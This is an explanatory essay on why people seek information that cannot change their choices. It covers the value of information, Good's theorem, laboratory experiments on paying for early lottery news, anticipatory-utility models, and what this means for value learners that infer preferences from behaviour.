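# Why People Seek Information They Cannot Use, and How a Value Learner Should Read It

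## Information that can change a choice and information that cannot

Information seeking is what people and other animals do to find out things they do not know, such as reading a forecast, opening an exam result or asking a doctor what a scan showed. Many of the psychologists, economists and neuroscientists who study it start from an account in decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. On that account, information is valuable because it can help a person choose a better action, and its value is the resulting improvement in the outcome.

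This covers a great deal of ordinary behaviour, such as asking the price in a second shop before buying in the first, but it also leaves a good deal out. People follow trials in countries they will never visit, stay up for the score of a match they cannot affect, and, in laboratory experiments, give up money to learn the result of a lottery a little sooner. Hsiung (2023), in *Motivational States Shape the Process of Information Seeking*, points out that time and energy are limited, so if information matters only for the rewards it helps a person get, it is hard to see why anyone would spend them on information that helps with none.

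### What information is worth to someone with a choice to make

Suppose a person can take a certain 6 or bet on a fair coin that has already landed out of sight. The bet gives 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The numbers are units of whatever the person cares about, so a higher average is always better. Without more information, the bet is worth 5 on average, so the sensible choice is the certain 6.

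Now suppose the person can look at the coin before choosing. Half the time it shows heads, and they take the bet and get 10. The other half it shows tails, and they take the sure 6. Looking raises the expected payoff from 6 to 8, so it is worth paying up to 2 for the look.

If the person has already signed up for the bet and cannot withdraw, looking is worth 0, although the coin, the stakes and the news are the same as before. If they look, they learn half the time that they have won 10 and half the time that they have won nothing, which averages 5. Their average is also 5 if they do not look.

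The instrumental value of information is this difference: the expected payoff of choosing after learning, minus the expected payoff of choosing before.

$$\text{value of information} \;=\; \sum_{k} P(k)\,\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid k]\;-\;\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

Here $a$ is an option open to the person, $u(a)$ is its payoff, $k$ is something the person might learn, and $P(k)$ is the chance of learning it. The person picks the best option after learning $k$ in the term to the left of the minus sign, and picks one option without learning $k$ in the term to the right.

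When only one option is open, there is nothing to choose and the two sides are equal. This is because, if a person's beliefs follow the rules of probability, their belief after learning something will on average equal their belief beforehand. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, gives the intuition that someone who expects new information to move their opinion in a particular direction should have moved it already. So a person stuck with the bet should expect good and bad news to balance out.

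Genuine information can also be worth nothing to someone who does have a choice. Suppose that instead of looking at the coin, the person hears a tip that is right 70% of the time whichever way the coin fell. After a tip of "heads" the bet is worth 7, which beats 6. After a tip of "tails" it is worth 3, so the person takes the 6. The average is 6.5, so the tip is worth 0.5. If the tip is right only 55% of the time, the bet is never worth more than 5.5, and the person takes the 6 whatever they hear. The tip is then worth 0, even though it makes them slightly less uncertain about the coin.

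### Good's theorem

In all these cases the value of information is positive or zero. The statistician I. J. Good proved more generally in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility for a standard expected-utility maximiser.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts the puzzle Good was answering, which the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Someone betting on a horse called Eclipse can work out its probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given that fact and many others. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so why does everyone prefer to bet using the one based on more evidence? Good answered that the better-informed bet has an expected payoff at least as high, and often higher.

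The proof splits each option's expected payoff into the parts that come from each possible piece of news. In the coin example, the sure 6 contributes 3 from the cases where the coin shows heads and 3 from the cases where it shows tails. The bet contributes 5 from heads and 0 from tails. A person who chooses without looking must take both parts of the same option, so the most they can expect is 6. A person who looks first can take the better option in each case, 5 from heads and 3 from tails, and expect 8. Choosing the best option for each piece of news can never give a lower expected payoff than choosing one option for all of them. The two are equal only when one option is best whatever the news, as with the 55% tip. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to taxation, where a government that wants the highest total income can do at least as well if it may set a different regime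 in each State as it can if it must impose a single regime on the whole country.

Others saw this before Good. Torsell credits the logician Janina Hosiasson with a closely related argument about repeated bets, published in 1931, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left a short proof among his papers. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990) treats the payoff a person can expect as a function of how probable they think a proposition is, and shows that the curve bends upwards. In the coin example, the curve stays flat at 6 until the probability of heads reaches 0.6 and then climbs to 10. Looking at the coin moves a person's probability of heads from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. The average payoff at those two ends is 8 and the payoff at 0.5 is 6, so the look is worth 2.

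The theorem applies only if the person updates their beliefs by the rules of probability and then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Looking must also not alter the facts that the bet depends on. The gain is only in expectation, since, as Ahmed and Salow stress, a tip may mislead and leave the person who listens to it worse off.

They also argue that the theorem can fail. In one of their cases, a person glances at an unmarked clock and can tell the position of the hand only to within one place either side. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the person bets on "even" and loses. The same reasoning applies wherever the hand is, so the person loses whenever they look. The argument depends on a disputed view of perception, that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they have received, and it is hard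 to say how often real decisions are like this.

The online note *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a much more ordinary exception. A reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and prefers the novel for its suspense. They could first read a free summary that names the villain, but it would spoil the novel, and they would then prefer the biography. If the unspoiled novel is worth 10 to the reader, the biography 6 and the spoiled novel 3, then choosing without the summary yields 10 and choosing with it yields 6, so the free information leaves the reader worse off by 4.

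The proof fails here because it assumes that an option's payoff depends only on the option and the facts, not on whether the person knows the facts. The reader's payoff is a belief-dependent reward, which varies with both what they believe and what is true. Ahmed and Salow's reading of "free" would save the theorem, because it rules out anything the person counts as a cost, and a ruined novel is surely a cost. But then nobody can say whether a piece of information is free without first knowing how the person feels about knowing it, and those feelings are what is in question when people seek out or avoid news they cannot use.

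We can also compare sources of information without fixing on any one decision. In what economists call the Blackwell ordering, one source ranks at least as high as another if every expected-utility maximiser does at least as well with it, whatever they have to decide. This happens exactly when adding noise to the first source could produce the second, as one could turn a clear look at the coin into the 70% tip. Blackwell proved this for two possible states of the world in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), and for experiments with any number of outcomes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

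### Information that can change nothing

Non-instrumental information cannot change any choice open to the person who receives it, so its instrumental value is zero. In Hsiung's example, the local weather forecast helps a person decide whether to pack an umbrella, but the forecast for a distant region does not help them prepare for the day.

Whether information is instrumental depends on the choices a person has, rather than on its subject. A forecast for a distant place becomes instrumental as soon as someone has a ticket to go there and a suitcase to pack. The result of a finished football match is non-instrumental to most supporters, but a newspaper editor uses it to decide what goes on the back page, and someone whose brother supports the losing side may use it to decide whether to phone him tonight.

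Whether a medical test result can change a choice may depend on which treatment is available. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives an example in which 1% of people have a condition, and a test comes out positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. Because the condition is rare, a positive result raises the chance of having it only to about 16%. If a mild treatment is worth taking whenever that chance is above 10%, the result decides whether the patient takes it. But if the sole treatment is an operation worth having only if the patient is more likely than not to have the condition, the patient will decline it whatever the result, so the result is non-instrumental.

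The first result is non-instrumental only for today's operation, because the patient might take a second test. If the two tests' errors are independent, two positives in a row put the chance at about 78%, and the operation makes sense after all. The patient could therefore use the first result to decide whether a second test was worth the trouble. Information that is useless now may be useful later, so the formula gives the right answer only if it includes every later choice that the information might affect. Exploration differs from idle curiosity in the same way, since a person who explores gives up something now, such as a reliable dinner to try an unfamiliar restaurant, in order to choose better later.

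Outside the laboratory, it is very hard to show that a fact will never be useful. Someone who reads about a distant war may one day vote on it, or talk about it at dinner. Researchers therefore rely heavily on artificial lotteries. In the ones Hsiung describes, people choose between learning the outcome of a gamble immediately and waiting for it to appear. Learning it early does not help them win more in later rounds or understand the task better.

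Standard theory implies that a person should be indifferent to information in such cases and never pay for it. *Generalized stochastic differential utility and preference for information*, a mathematical paper, separates the extrinsic motive for acquiring information, which is that it helps with planning, from the intrinsic one, which is that people like or dislike having it. The standard expected-utility model leaves out the intrinsic motive. It assigns two people the same utility if they will consume exactly the same things with the same probabilities, even if one learns much more along the way.

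### What someone's choices reveal about what they want

People do pay for information that cannot change their choices, and the difference between terminal and instrumental preferences helps describe what they want from it. A terminal preference is a wish for something for its own sake, while an instrumental preference is a wish for something because of what it leads to. A man who walks to the station to catch a train has an instrumental preference for walking, so he accepts a lift if a neighbour offers one. His sister turns the lift down because she likes to walk, which is a terminal preference.

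Information is instrumental if it can change a choice, while a preference is instrumental if it serves a further end. A person can therefore have an instrumental preference for non-instrumental information. For example, a patient may be waiting for the result of a test for an untreatable disease, with no plans that the result would alter. The result is non-instrumental because it can change no choice, but the patient may want it only to stop lying awake. That preference is instrumental, with peace of mind as the end. Another patient might want to know even if knowing brought no relief, which would be a terminal preference for knowing.

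The two patients behave alike, which is a problem for an observer who has only their behaviour to go on, such as a value learner. Such a system infers what a person wants from their choices, so as to predict or serve them. A simple example is a thermostat that records how a household turns the dial and then sets the temperature to match.

A value learner needs some assumption about how wants turn into choices, because people are not perfectly consistent. A woman who prefers tea to coffee will still order coffee on some mornings, and a system that took every order at face value would conclude that her tastes had flipped overnight. The Boltzmann choice model, also known as softmax, is a common way of allowing for this. It is the assumption that better options are chosen more often, with one parameter, usually written $\beta$, for how consistent the chooser is:

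$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

$U(a)$ is how much the person values option $a$, and the sum runs over all their options. If the woman values tea one unit more than coffee, she orders it on 73% of mornings with $\beta=1$ and on 95% with $\beta=3$. With $\beta=0$ she orders each half the time. The learner applies the formula in reverse, inferring from a long record of mostly tea that she values tea more.

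In the earlier bet, a learner might assume that people want only the payoffs. One person can choose between the bet and the sure 6, and pays 1 to see the coin. This makes sense, because paying raises their average from 6 to 7. A second person has already committed to the bet and also pays 1 to see the coin, which lowers their average from 5 to 4. With $\beta=1$ the model gives this choice a probability of 27%, so a single case could be a mistake. But if the second person pays nearly every time, no positive value of $\beta$ can explain it, because the model always makes the worse option less likely.

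So the learner has left something out. Perhaps the person has misunderstood the rules and thinks they can still withdraw, and explaining the rules would save them the money. They may be anxious and paying for relief, or they may simply like to know. In either case, it would help to show them the coin straight away for free. Or they may be following a habit of finding things out that serves them well elsewhere but not in this game. The payment is the same in every case, so it is unclear what the learner should record when someone pays to know.

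## Experiments in which people pay for information they cannot use

Like the bettor who cannot withdraw but still pays to see the coin, some people in experiments pay for information they cannot use. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) offered 80 people early information about the results of small lotteries, which nobody could change, and measured how much of their winnings they would give up to get it. Many earlier experiments had not settled whether people would pay for such information, because it had some use in the task or because people only said in a survey that they would pay.

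### A lottery with early news for sale

In each round, participants had an even chance of winning 20 Australian cents or nothing. While they waited 18 seconds for the result, they watched five cards, each red or black, turn over one every three seconds. They could watch either of two sets. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. In the other set, the colours were random and unrelated to the result. The screen showed beforehand which set was informative and what it cost.

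The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the participant paid only after a win. At a price of 5 cents, a winning round paid 15 cents with the informative set and 20 with the other, and a losing round paid nothing with either. The informative set therefore never paid more, and half the time it paid less, so no attitude to risk could make it the better choice for someone who wants only money. Nobody could lose money in a round, so a fear of losses cannot explain what people did.

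In the first experiment, 40 people played 112 rounds each. They chose the informative set in 44% of rounds and gave up an average of 2.87% of the money they could have won. Choosing it every time would have cost them about 11%. Lottery winnings averaged $9.10, so the early news cost the average participant less than 30 cents over an hour.

People chose the informative set far more than half the time when it was free, and less often with each rise in price. Bennett and colleagues tested whether the share at each price was above zero, and it was, even at 5 cents. Mistakes alone could have produced that result, since some participants admitted afterwards that they had sometimes pressed the wrong key. But participants chose the informative set in 44% of rounds overall. The four prices, including free, came up equally often, so even if everyone had taken the free information every time, they must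 have paid in about a quarter of the other rounds to reach that average, which is much more often than mistakes would explain.

The second experiment repeated the first with 40 new people and varied the speed of the cards, which turned over every 1, 3 or 5 seconds. The results were very similar. People chose the informative set 43% of the time and gave up 2.75% of their winnings. They bought the information less often when the cards were slow, but speed had a much smaller effect than price. Slower cards also lengthened the whole wait, from 6 seconds to 30, so speed and waiting time changed together.

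### A penalty for time spent not knowing

Bennett and colleagues compared two models of these choices. In the first, people care only about money, so the two sets are equally good when the information is free, and the informative set is worse when the information costs money. Under the Boltzmann choice model, such a person takes free information half the time and costly information less than half the time. Each of the 40 participants chose the informative set more often than this model predicted.

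The second model, the uncertainty-penalty model, adds a dislike of spending time not knowing. It treats a round as a series of positions, one for each combination of cards seen so far, and gives each position a value:

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,\big[R(s,s')+V(s')\,e^{-kH(s')}\big]$$

Here $s$ is the present position, $s'$ is a position that may come next, and $R$ is any money received on the way from one to the other. $H$ is the entropy of the result, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 when a win and a loss are equally likely and 0 when the result is certain:

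$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

with $p$ the chance of winning from that position. The number $k$ differs from person to person and sets how strongly they dislike uncertainty. If $k$ is zero, the penalty disappears and only money counts.

Suppose the first three cards of the informative set are black. The chance of a win rises from 50% to 69%, then to 88%, then to 100%, and the entropy falls from 1 to 0.90, then 0.54, then 0. With the uninformative set, the entropy stays at 1 through all five cards. Every card that leaves the result uncertain reduces the value of the outcome to come, so the uninformative set loses more value. If we count one penalty per card, someone with $k=0.1$ values the uninformative set at about 6.1 cents and the free informative set at about 7.7. They would give up as much as 4.2 cents of a win for the information, so they would tend to buy at 1 and 3 cents and refuse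 at 5. Someone with $k=0.05$ would give up at most about 2.2 cents.

The uncertainty-penalty model fitted much better than the money-only model. Bennett and colleagues scored both on a standard criterion that rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter, so lower scores are better. The uncertainty-penalty model scored 1,209, against 2,212 for the money-only model, and it better described 37 of the 40 people. It still did better when the researchers excluded all the rounds in which the information was free.

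This is strong evidence that people wanted something besides money, but weaker evidence that they wanted relief from uncertainty. Every round in the first experiment had the same odds and the same prize, so $k$ only sets the price at which each person stops buying. A model in which people like the informative set by a fixed amount, regardless of uncertainty, would also set such a price. In both models, the advantage of the informative set falls linearly as the price rises and reaches zero at the stopping price. The Boltzmann parameter absorbs any difference in slope, so the two models would fit these choices equally well.

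Bennett and colleagues also note that rewriting the penalty for uncertainty as a bonus for each bit of information gained gives the same predictions about behaviour. Choices in this task therefore cannot show whether people were escaping an unpleasant state or pursuing a pleasant one.

The speed result doesn't fit the model well either. The model's penalty applies per card, so the speed of the cards should make no difference. If the penalty applied per second, the informative set would spare people more discomfort when the cards were slow. People should then have bought it more often, but they bought it less. Bennett and colleagues suggest that people may value later information less, as they do later money, but adding this discounting to the model did not improve the fit for most participants.

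### Paying in pain, effort and the risk of a shock

A few cents may be too small a price to show how much people want information. *When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023) instead tested whether 40 people would accept pain in exchange for information. The researchers placed a heated probe on each participant's forearm and first found the temperatures that the person rated as low, moderate and high pain, which averaged 38, 42 and 46°C.

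In each round, a coin flip earned the participant one of two amounts, for example 40 or 60 points, which they expected to exchange for money. They knew both amounts but not which side of the coin earned which. If they accepted the heat, they found out and could see how much they had won. If they refused, they saw the coin land without learning the amount. The winnings went into their total either way. Refusing didn't shorten the task, because a pause of the same length replaced the heat.

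People accepted less often as the pain increased, but they accepted high pain in nearly half of the rounds that offered it. Someone who cared only about money and comfort would have done best to refuse every time. People also accepted more often when the average prize was larger and when the gap between the two prizes was wider.

The 2016 model does not predict the effect of the gap. Its penalty depends on the odds and scales with the average payoff, so it can explain why people wanted news of bigger prizes. But a flip for 40 or 60 points has the same average and entropy as a flip for 25 or 75, so under the model the gap should make no difference. Bode and colleagues suggest that higher stakes make the uncertainty itself more unpleasant. This is plausible, but it requires a broader measure of uncertainty than one computed from probabilities alone.

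They also cite evidence that people will exert physical effort for information they cannot use. In one experiment, 26 people in a brain scanner played a nine-card lottery for 10 cents, with some of the cards already face up. To see the rest early, they had to squeeze a hand grip with 13% to 78% of their maximum force. Declining took only the lightest squeeze, and the result appeared a few seconds later either way. Anyone who failed to reach the force they had chosen forfeited the lottery, so harder squeezes also carried some risk.

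People asked to see the cards less often as the required effort rose. The odds now varied from round to round, and people were keenest to look when a win and a loss were about equally likely. A liking for informative cards that didn't depend on the odds would not produce this pattern, so the effort experiment supports the role of uncertainty better than the original one. Participants were also keener to look when they would probably win than when they would probably lose, which suggests that the pleasure of expecting good news also plays a part. The best of the 21 models the researchers compared included both effects and let people differ in how uncertain a given set of odds felt to them.

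In *The seductive lure of curiosity*, FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama (2020) review experiments in which people risked an electric shock for information. In one, by Lau and colleagues, participants watched a magic trick or read a trivia question and could then risk a shock to get the solution. In other rounds they could risk a shock for food. Some people took the risk for both. Brain regions that respond to reward were active when they did, and the active regions overlapped for food and answers. Another experiment, by Hsee and Ruan, used joke pens, some of which gave a small shock when clicked. People clicked more pens when they didn't know which ones would shock them.

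The shock experiments show that people accept physical risk to satisfy curiosity, but they are less clear evidence that people seek information they cannot use. People can tell their friends the secret of a magic trick, and the answer to a trivia question may come up again, whereas the result of a 20-cent lottery has hardly any use outside the laboratory. With the joke pens, people learn that a pen gives a shock by receiving one, so the harm and the information come together.

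### Choosing the gamble, and a hand in ice water

In the lotteries described so far, the computer picked the gamble, so the Melbourne participants had made no earlier decision that the news could reassure them about. Bennett and colleagues point out that this helps to rule out an explanation from the economists Eliaz and Schotter, who concluded from an experiment that people buy useless information to feel surer about a decision they have already made.

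Making a choice seems to increase the demand for information. In one experiment, 39 people picked one of three roulette wheels, which they knew had identical odds. Half the time, the computer overruled them and picked another wheel. They then rated their confidence of winning and bid up to 5 points to see the result of a spin worth 50 points.

Participants bid to see the result, and the computer drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid that price and saw the result. If it was lower, they paid nothing and never saw it. Because the bid determined whether they bought the information but not how much they paid, participants did best by bidding exactly what it was worth to them. Bidding more risked overpaying, and bidding less risked missing the information at a price they would have accepted.

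People bid more when the computer had accepted their choice of wheel, mainly when the chance of winning was 40% or 60%. They were also about 2 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the odds were the same. This overconfidence doesn't seem to explain the higher bids, because a model in which people overestimated the odds of their own wheel fitted the bids less well than one in which choosing the wheel made them value settling the uncertainty more. The effect was small, and the researchers note that having a choice overruled may be annoying in itself, so it's not clear whether choosing raised the bids or losing the choice lowered them.

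If people buy information to calm their nerves, stress might make them pay more for it. Stress might also make them pay less, by distracting them from a trivial lottery. Bode, Jiwa and colleagues (2023) tested this with 67 people in *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*. About half held one hand in ice water for three minutes while an unfriendly experimenter watched and they saw their own face on camera. The others held a hand in warm water while nobody paid attention to them. Everyone then bid between 0 and 5 cents per round to learn the result of coin flips like those in the pain experiment.

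The ice water caused stress. Cortisol, a stress hormone, was still raised when the bidding ended, and the participants who were asked to rate their stress reported far more than the control group did. But the two groups bid about the same. A statistical comparison favoured the explanation without stress by a factor of about 7, which counts as moderate evidence that stress had no effect on bids. Both groups bid more for larger prizes and wider gaps, as in the pain experiment, so the task was sensitive enough to detect other influences.

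This suggests that whatever people get from early news does not depend much on how tense they already feel. Anxiety could still matter, since stress from ice water and a stranger's stare may have little to do with the mild unease of waiting for a coin flip. Bode and colleagues also acknowledge that stress may have raised some people's bids and lowered others', which a comparison between groups would miss, and that longer or more severe stress might have a different effect.

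### When people have to discover the price

In all the money experiments above, participants could see what the information cost. Outside the laboratory, people often have to notice over time what they lose by seeking information, such as when they work less well on days they keep checking the news. Embrey, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning*. They also tested whether people choose an informative option because they mistakenly believe it pays better.

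In one experiment, 47 people chose repeatedly between an option labelled "Find Out Now" and one labelled "Keep It Secret". Both won half the time, and the outcome came after 20 seconds. "Find Out Now" immediately showed a happy or sad face to indicate whether the person had won, while "Keep It Secret" showed a confused face that gave no information. Participants had to learn from the results that a win paid about 80 points with "Find Out Now" and about 120 with "Keep It Secret", so each choice of early news cost them an average of 20 points, or 2 US cents.

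Another 52 people chose between a square and a triangle, with the same payoffs but no early news. People learning by trial and error choose the worse option quite often, by mistake or because they are still trying it out. This group's choices show how often that happens without early news.

The odds of choosing the worse option were 1.76 times as high when it came with early news. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.03 (almost no effect) to 2.98. A second experiment with 253 students again found an effect when the informative option paid less, with odds 1.46 times as high. When both options paid the same, the odds were 1.32 times as high, which was barely statistically significant.

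When the informative option paid more, early news did not change how often people chose it. Embrey and colleagues call this surprising, and it is hard to reconcile with the simplest account, in which news adds a fixed amount to the value of any option that provides it. That added value should have made the better-paying option even more popular.

They also asked participants how many points each option gave. People's estimates were rough, but those for the informative option were not consistently too high. In the second experiment, there were a few differences between the groups, not all in the same direction. So people seem to have given up points without consistently overestimating what the informative option gave. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because many participants gave impossible answers, such as amounts over 1,000 points when no win was worth more than 130, and the researchers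 had to discard much of the data.

### Was the information really useless?

The argument from all these experiments depends on the participants knowing, as the researchers did, that the information had no use. A participant who believed that watching the informative cards improved their luck would have an ordinary instrumental reason to pay, since they would expect a better chance of winning.

Bennett and colleagues told participants that the computer had fixed every result in advance and that their choice of cards did not affect it. Participants' behaviour also stayed about the same over the seven blocks of the first experiment. If they had been buying the information to find out whether it helped, they should have bought less of it as they learned that it didn't.

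This makes a mistaken belief less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people can stay superstitious through a hundred rounds of a game they win half the time. The roulette experiment shows that people can accept that three wheels have the same odds and still feel luckier with the one they picked. But that illusion was worth about 2 points in 100, which would hardly justify giving up a quarter of a prize. It is even harder to see why someone would think a burn on the arm could affect a coin flip.

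Participants may also have bought information because they doubted that the experimenters would pay them honestly and wanted to keep count. This was no reason to buy in the 2016 task, where everyone saw the result at the end of each round whichever cards they had watched. It may have been a reason in the pain experiment and the two bidding experiments, where people who went without the information never learned the result of that round. Those three experiments therefore measure a wish to know the result at all, rather than a wish to know it a few seconds sooner, as in the 2016 task.

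Boredom is a more serious alternative explanation, because random cards are dull to watch and a person might choose the informative set just to have something worth looking at. Bennett and colleagues discuss a version of this idea from Beierholm and Dayan, who proposed that animals and people stop paying attention to an uninformative signal, and that the option offering it then loses value. To keep participants watching, Bennett's team replaced a card with a white X in about one round in ten. Participants had a second and a half to press a key, and a miss cost them a dollar, five times the prize. They caught about 97% of the Xs and did equally well with both sets of cards.

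So people were watching the random cards, but they may still have found them tedious. Bennett and colleagues accept this and propose testing it by making the white X more or less frequent and seeing whether the demand for information changes. The result with slow cards is weak evidence against boredom, because 30 seconds of meaningless cards should be more tedious than 6 seconds, yet people were less willing to pay to avoid the longer wait. Boredom could still explain the choices in the pain experiment. Someone who always refused the heat would have sat through 96 coin flips without ever learning what they had won, so people may have accepted mild pain to relieve the boredom.

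Another objection is that the stakes were too small for people to think about, but participants bought less at 3 cents than at 1, which careless people would not do so reliably. They also wanted the news more when the prizes were larger, and they put up with real pain to get it. None of these experiments shows whether the same person would give up 50 dollars of a possible 200 to hear the result a few seconds early. It would be rash to assume so, since people gave up only about 3% of their winnings.

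Participants also differed a great deal. In the first Bennett experiment, the standard deviation of people's choices was 20 percentage points around the average of 44%, and in the second it was 25 points. The money-only model better described 3 of the 40 people in the first experiment. In the roulette experiment, the researchers excluded four people who showed no interest in buying information, so the average bids come only from people with some interest in it.

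We know little about where these differences come from. In the pain experiment, people who scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire chose information more often when the pain was low, with correlations of about 0.35, but not when it was higher. Bode and colleagues warn against relying on this result because the sample was only 40 people. In the stress experiment, questionnaire scores were not significantly linked to bidding once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. That sample was also small, and the researchers calculated that they would need about 200 people to detect a correlation of 0.2.

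## Wanting to know early, or not at all

Some patients ask their doctor for every test result, and others ask not to be told. When no treatment exists, a theory in which only outcomes matter cannot explain either request. Economists have explained both by supposing that waiting for an outcome feels good or bad, and that news changes how the wait feels. Anticipatory utility is what a person feels now about a future outcome. Researchers often call the pleasant kind savouring and the unpleasant kind dread.

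### Caring about when the uncertainty ends

The formal theory began with timing rather than feelings. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, described people who care when uncertainty ends, even if the prizes, the odds and the date of payment stay the same. Instead of taking a single average over the outcomes, as the standard theory does, Kreps and Porteus average in two steps. For each piece of news $k$ that might come early, they work out the expected utility of the outcome given that news. They then put each result through another function, $\phi$, and average over the news:

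$$V=\sum_k P(k)\,\phi\big(\mathbb{E}[u\mid k]\big)$$

If $\phi$ is a straight line, the two steps reduce to one and timing makes no difference. If it bends upwards, the person prefers to learn early, and if it bends downwards, they prefer to learn late. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) extended the theory to people who make a series of decisions over time.

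The Kreps–Porteus model builds in what Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, call a "pure psychic preference" for early or late resolution, separate from any use of early news for planning. It gives no reason for that preference. In 2001 the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy put feelings into the theory, by letting a person's utility depend on what they feel while they wait as well as on what happens. In a simple version, the outcome is either good, worth 1, or bad, worth 0. Someone who gives the good outcome a probability $p$ feels $g(p)$ during the wait. If they may hear some news $k$ at the start, which moves their probability to $p_k$, they can expect a total of

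$$W=\sum_k P(k)\,g(p_k)\;+\;p$$

The $p$ at the end is the average worth of the outcome itself, and it is the same with or without the news, because beliefs after news average out to the belief beforehand. Early news is therefore worth the difference it makes to the wait:

$$\sum_k P(k)\,g(p_k)\;-\;g(p)$$

In this simple case the two theories predict the same choices, since setting $\phi(p)=g(p)+p$ turns one formula into the other. An observer who sees only those choices could not tell whether people are acting on feelings about the future or simply prefer early news.

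### Why the shape of the feeling matters

Imagine two people who have each applied for a job and have an even chance of getting it. The employer has already decided, and will write to them in a month. Each would feel 0 during the month if they knew they had been rejected, and 1 if they knew they had the job.

One of them has $g(p)=p^2$. An even chance gives her only a quarter of the pleasure of certainty, so she feels 0.25 if she waits without news. If a friend in the office tells her the decision today, she is equally likely to feel 1 or 0, which averages 0.5, so she wants to know.

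The other applicant has $g(p)=\sqrt{p}$, so an even chance gives him 0.71, most of the pleasure of certainty. The friend's news would still average 0.5, so he would rather not hear it. He judges the odds correctly and wants the job as much as she does, and they differ only in the shape of the curve. Someone with a straight line, $g(p)=p$, would average 0.5 either way and wouldn't care whether they heard the news early.

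Ramsey's curve for useful information works in the same way, but unlike a curve for feelings, which can bend downwards, it never does, because a person who learns something can switch to a better option.

The same curve can also make a person seek news about a possible gain and avoid news about a possible loss. Suppose the applicant with the $p^2$ curve instead has a job she may lose, and her dread is proportional to the square of the probability of losing it. At even odds she feels −0.25 without news and −0.5 on average with it, so she would rather not know. Certainty has a disproportionate effect on her whether the possible outcome is a gain or a loss.

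Feelings about a result also last as long as the wait for it, so early news should matter more when the wait is longer. In 2016, Iigaya, Story and colleagues found that people preferred advance news of a reward more strongly when they had longer to wait for it. In their model, the surprise of good news boosts the savouring that follows. The slow cards in the Melbourne lotteries are a poor test of this idea because they delayed the news as well as the result.

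### Good news, bad news and plain uncertainty

In an experiment by Charpentier and colleagues (2018), people paid to learn about likely gains and to stay ignorant of likely losses. The $p^2$ curve produces this pattern. However, they also sought information more when the odds were most uncertain, for losses as well as gains. The curve implies that people should be most reluctant to learn about the most uncertain losses, because its penalty for finding out about a loss of probability $q$ is $q(1-q)$, which is largest at even odds.

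Van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity or savouring?*, tested this directly by showing people a vase of 20 marbles, some red and some blue, with an amount of money attached to each colour. The computer drew a marble, and the person won or lost the amount for its colour whether or not they saw the draw. Across three experiments, 100 people rated their curiosity about the result from 1 to 4. In a fourth, 34 people could see the result only by waiting another 3 to 6 seconds.

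People were more curious about gains than losses. Average curiosity ratings ranged from 2.7 to 3.0 for gains and from 2.3 to 2.5 for losses, and people chose to wait in 55% of rounds with gains and 36% of rounds with losses. Larger possible losses made people less willing to wait, as dread would suggest. But greater uncertainty made them more curious about both gains and losses, and there was some sign of a stronger effect for gains in only one of the four experiments. Van Lieshout and colleagues conclude that people have separate motives to reduce uncertainty and to receive good news.

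They also cite an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues (2019) that measured how these motives combine within each person. In each round, the computer drew one prize from each of two lotteries and paid the sum. Before the draw, participants saw the average and spread of each lottery's prizes and chose which of the two prizes to see. They never learned the other.

The 257 participants tended to look at the prize with the wider spread, but also at the one that was likely to be larger. Someone who cares only about the total should always look at the prize with the wider spread, whatever the averages, since that removes more of the uncertainty about the sum. About half of the participants (127) clearly responded to both the spread and the average. Another 43 responded only to the spread and 45 only to the average, while 14 responded to neither.

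Kobayashi and colleagues explain why people are keener to learn about larger prizes by supposing that people savour each possible prize separately, and that savouring increases more than in proportion to the prize's probability. For example, suppose someone savours each possible amount in proportion to the square of its probability. A lottery with five equally likely amounts averaging 300 points then gives them 60 points of savouring before they look and 300 on average afterwards, a gain of 240. A similar lottery averaging 210 points gives them 42 before and 210 after, a gain of 168. They would therefore prefer to look at the lottery with the higher average even if both had the same spread.

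When 140 participants repeated the task with losses, they tended to look at the smaller one, though less consistently. This again fits the example, because becoming certain of a loss increases the dread, and a smaller loss increases it less. The motives seemed fairly stable within a person. The strength of people's responses to spread had a correlation of 0.65 between gains and losses, and for the average prize the correlation was 0.49.

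Participants paid nothing to look. In a separate task, 90 of them could give up points for early news, and the typical participant gave up about 27 points, worth 5 US cents. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people look at when looking is free than of how much they want to see it.

### Clues that leave room for hope

Many real sources lie between full news and no news, and they also differ in which outcome they can confirm. Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2023), in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, compare two mentors with opinions on whether a journal will accept a paper. One gives a thumbs-up only when he is nearly sure of success, and the other gives a thumbs-down only when she is nearly sure of failure. Their opinions can be equally informative overall, but his is positively skewed, because his good news is rare and removes most of the doubt. Hers is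 negatively skewed, because the same is true of her bad news.

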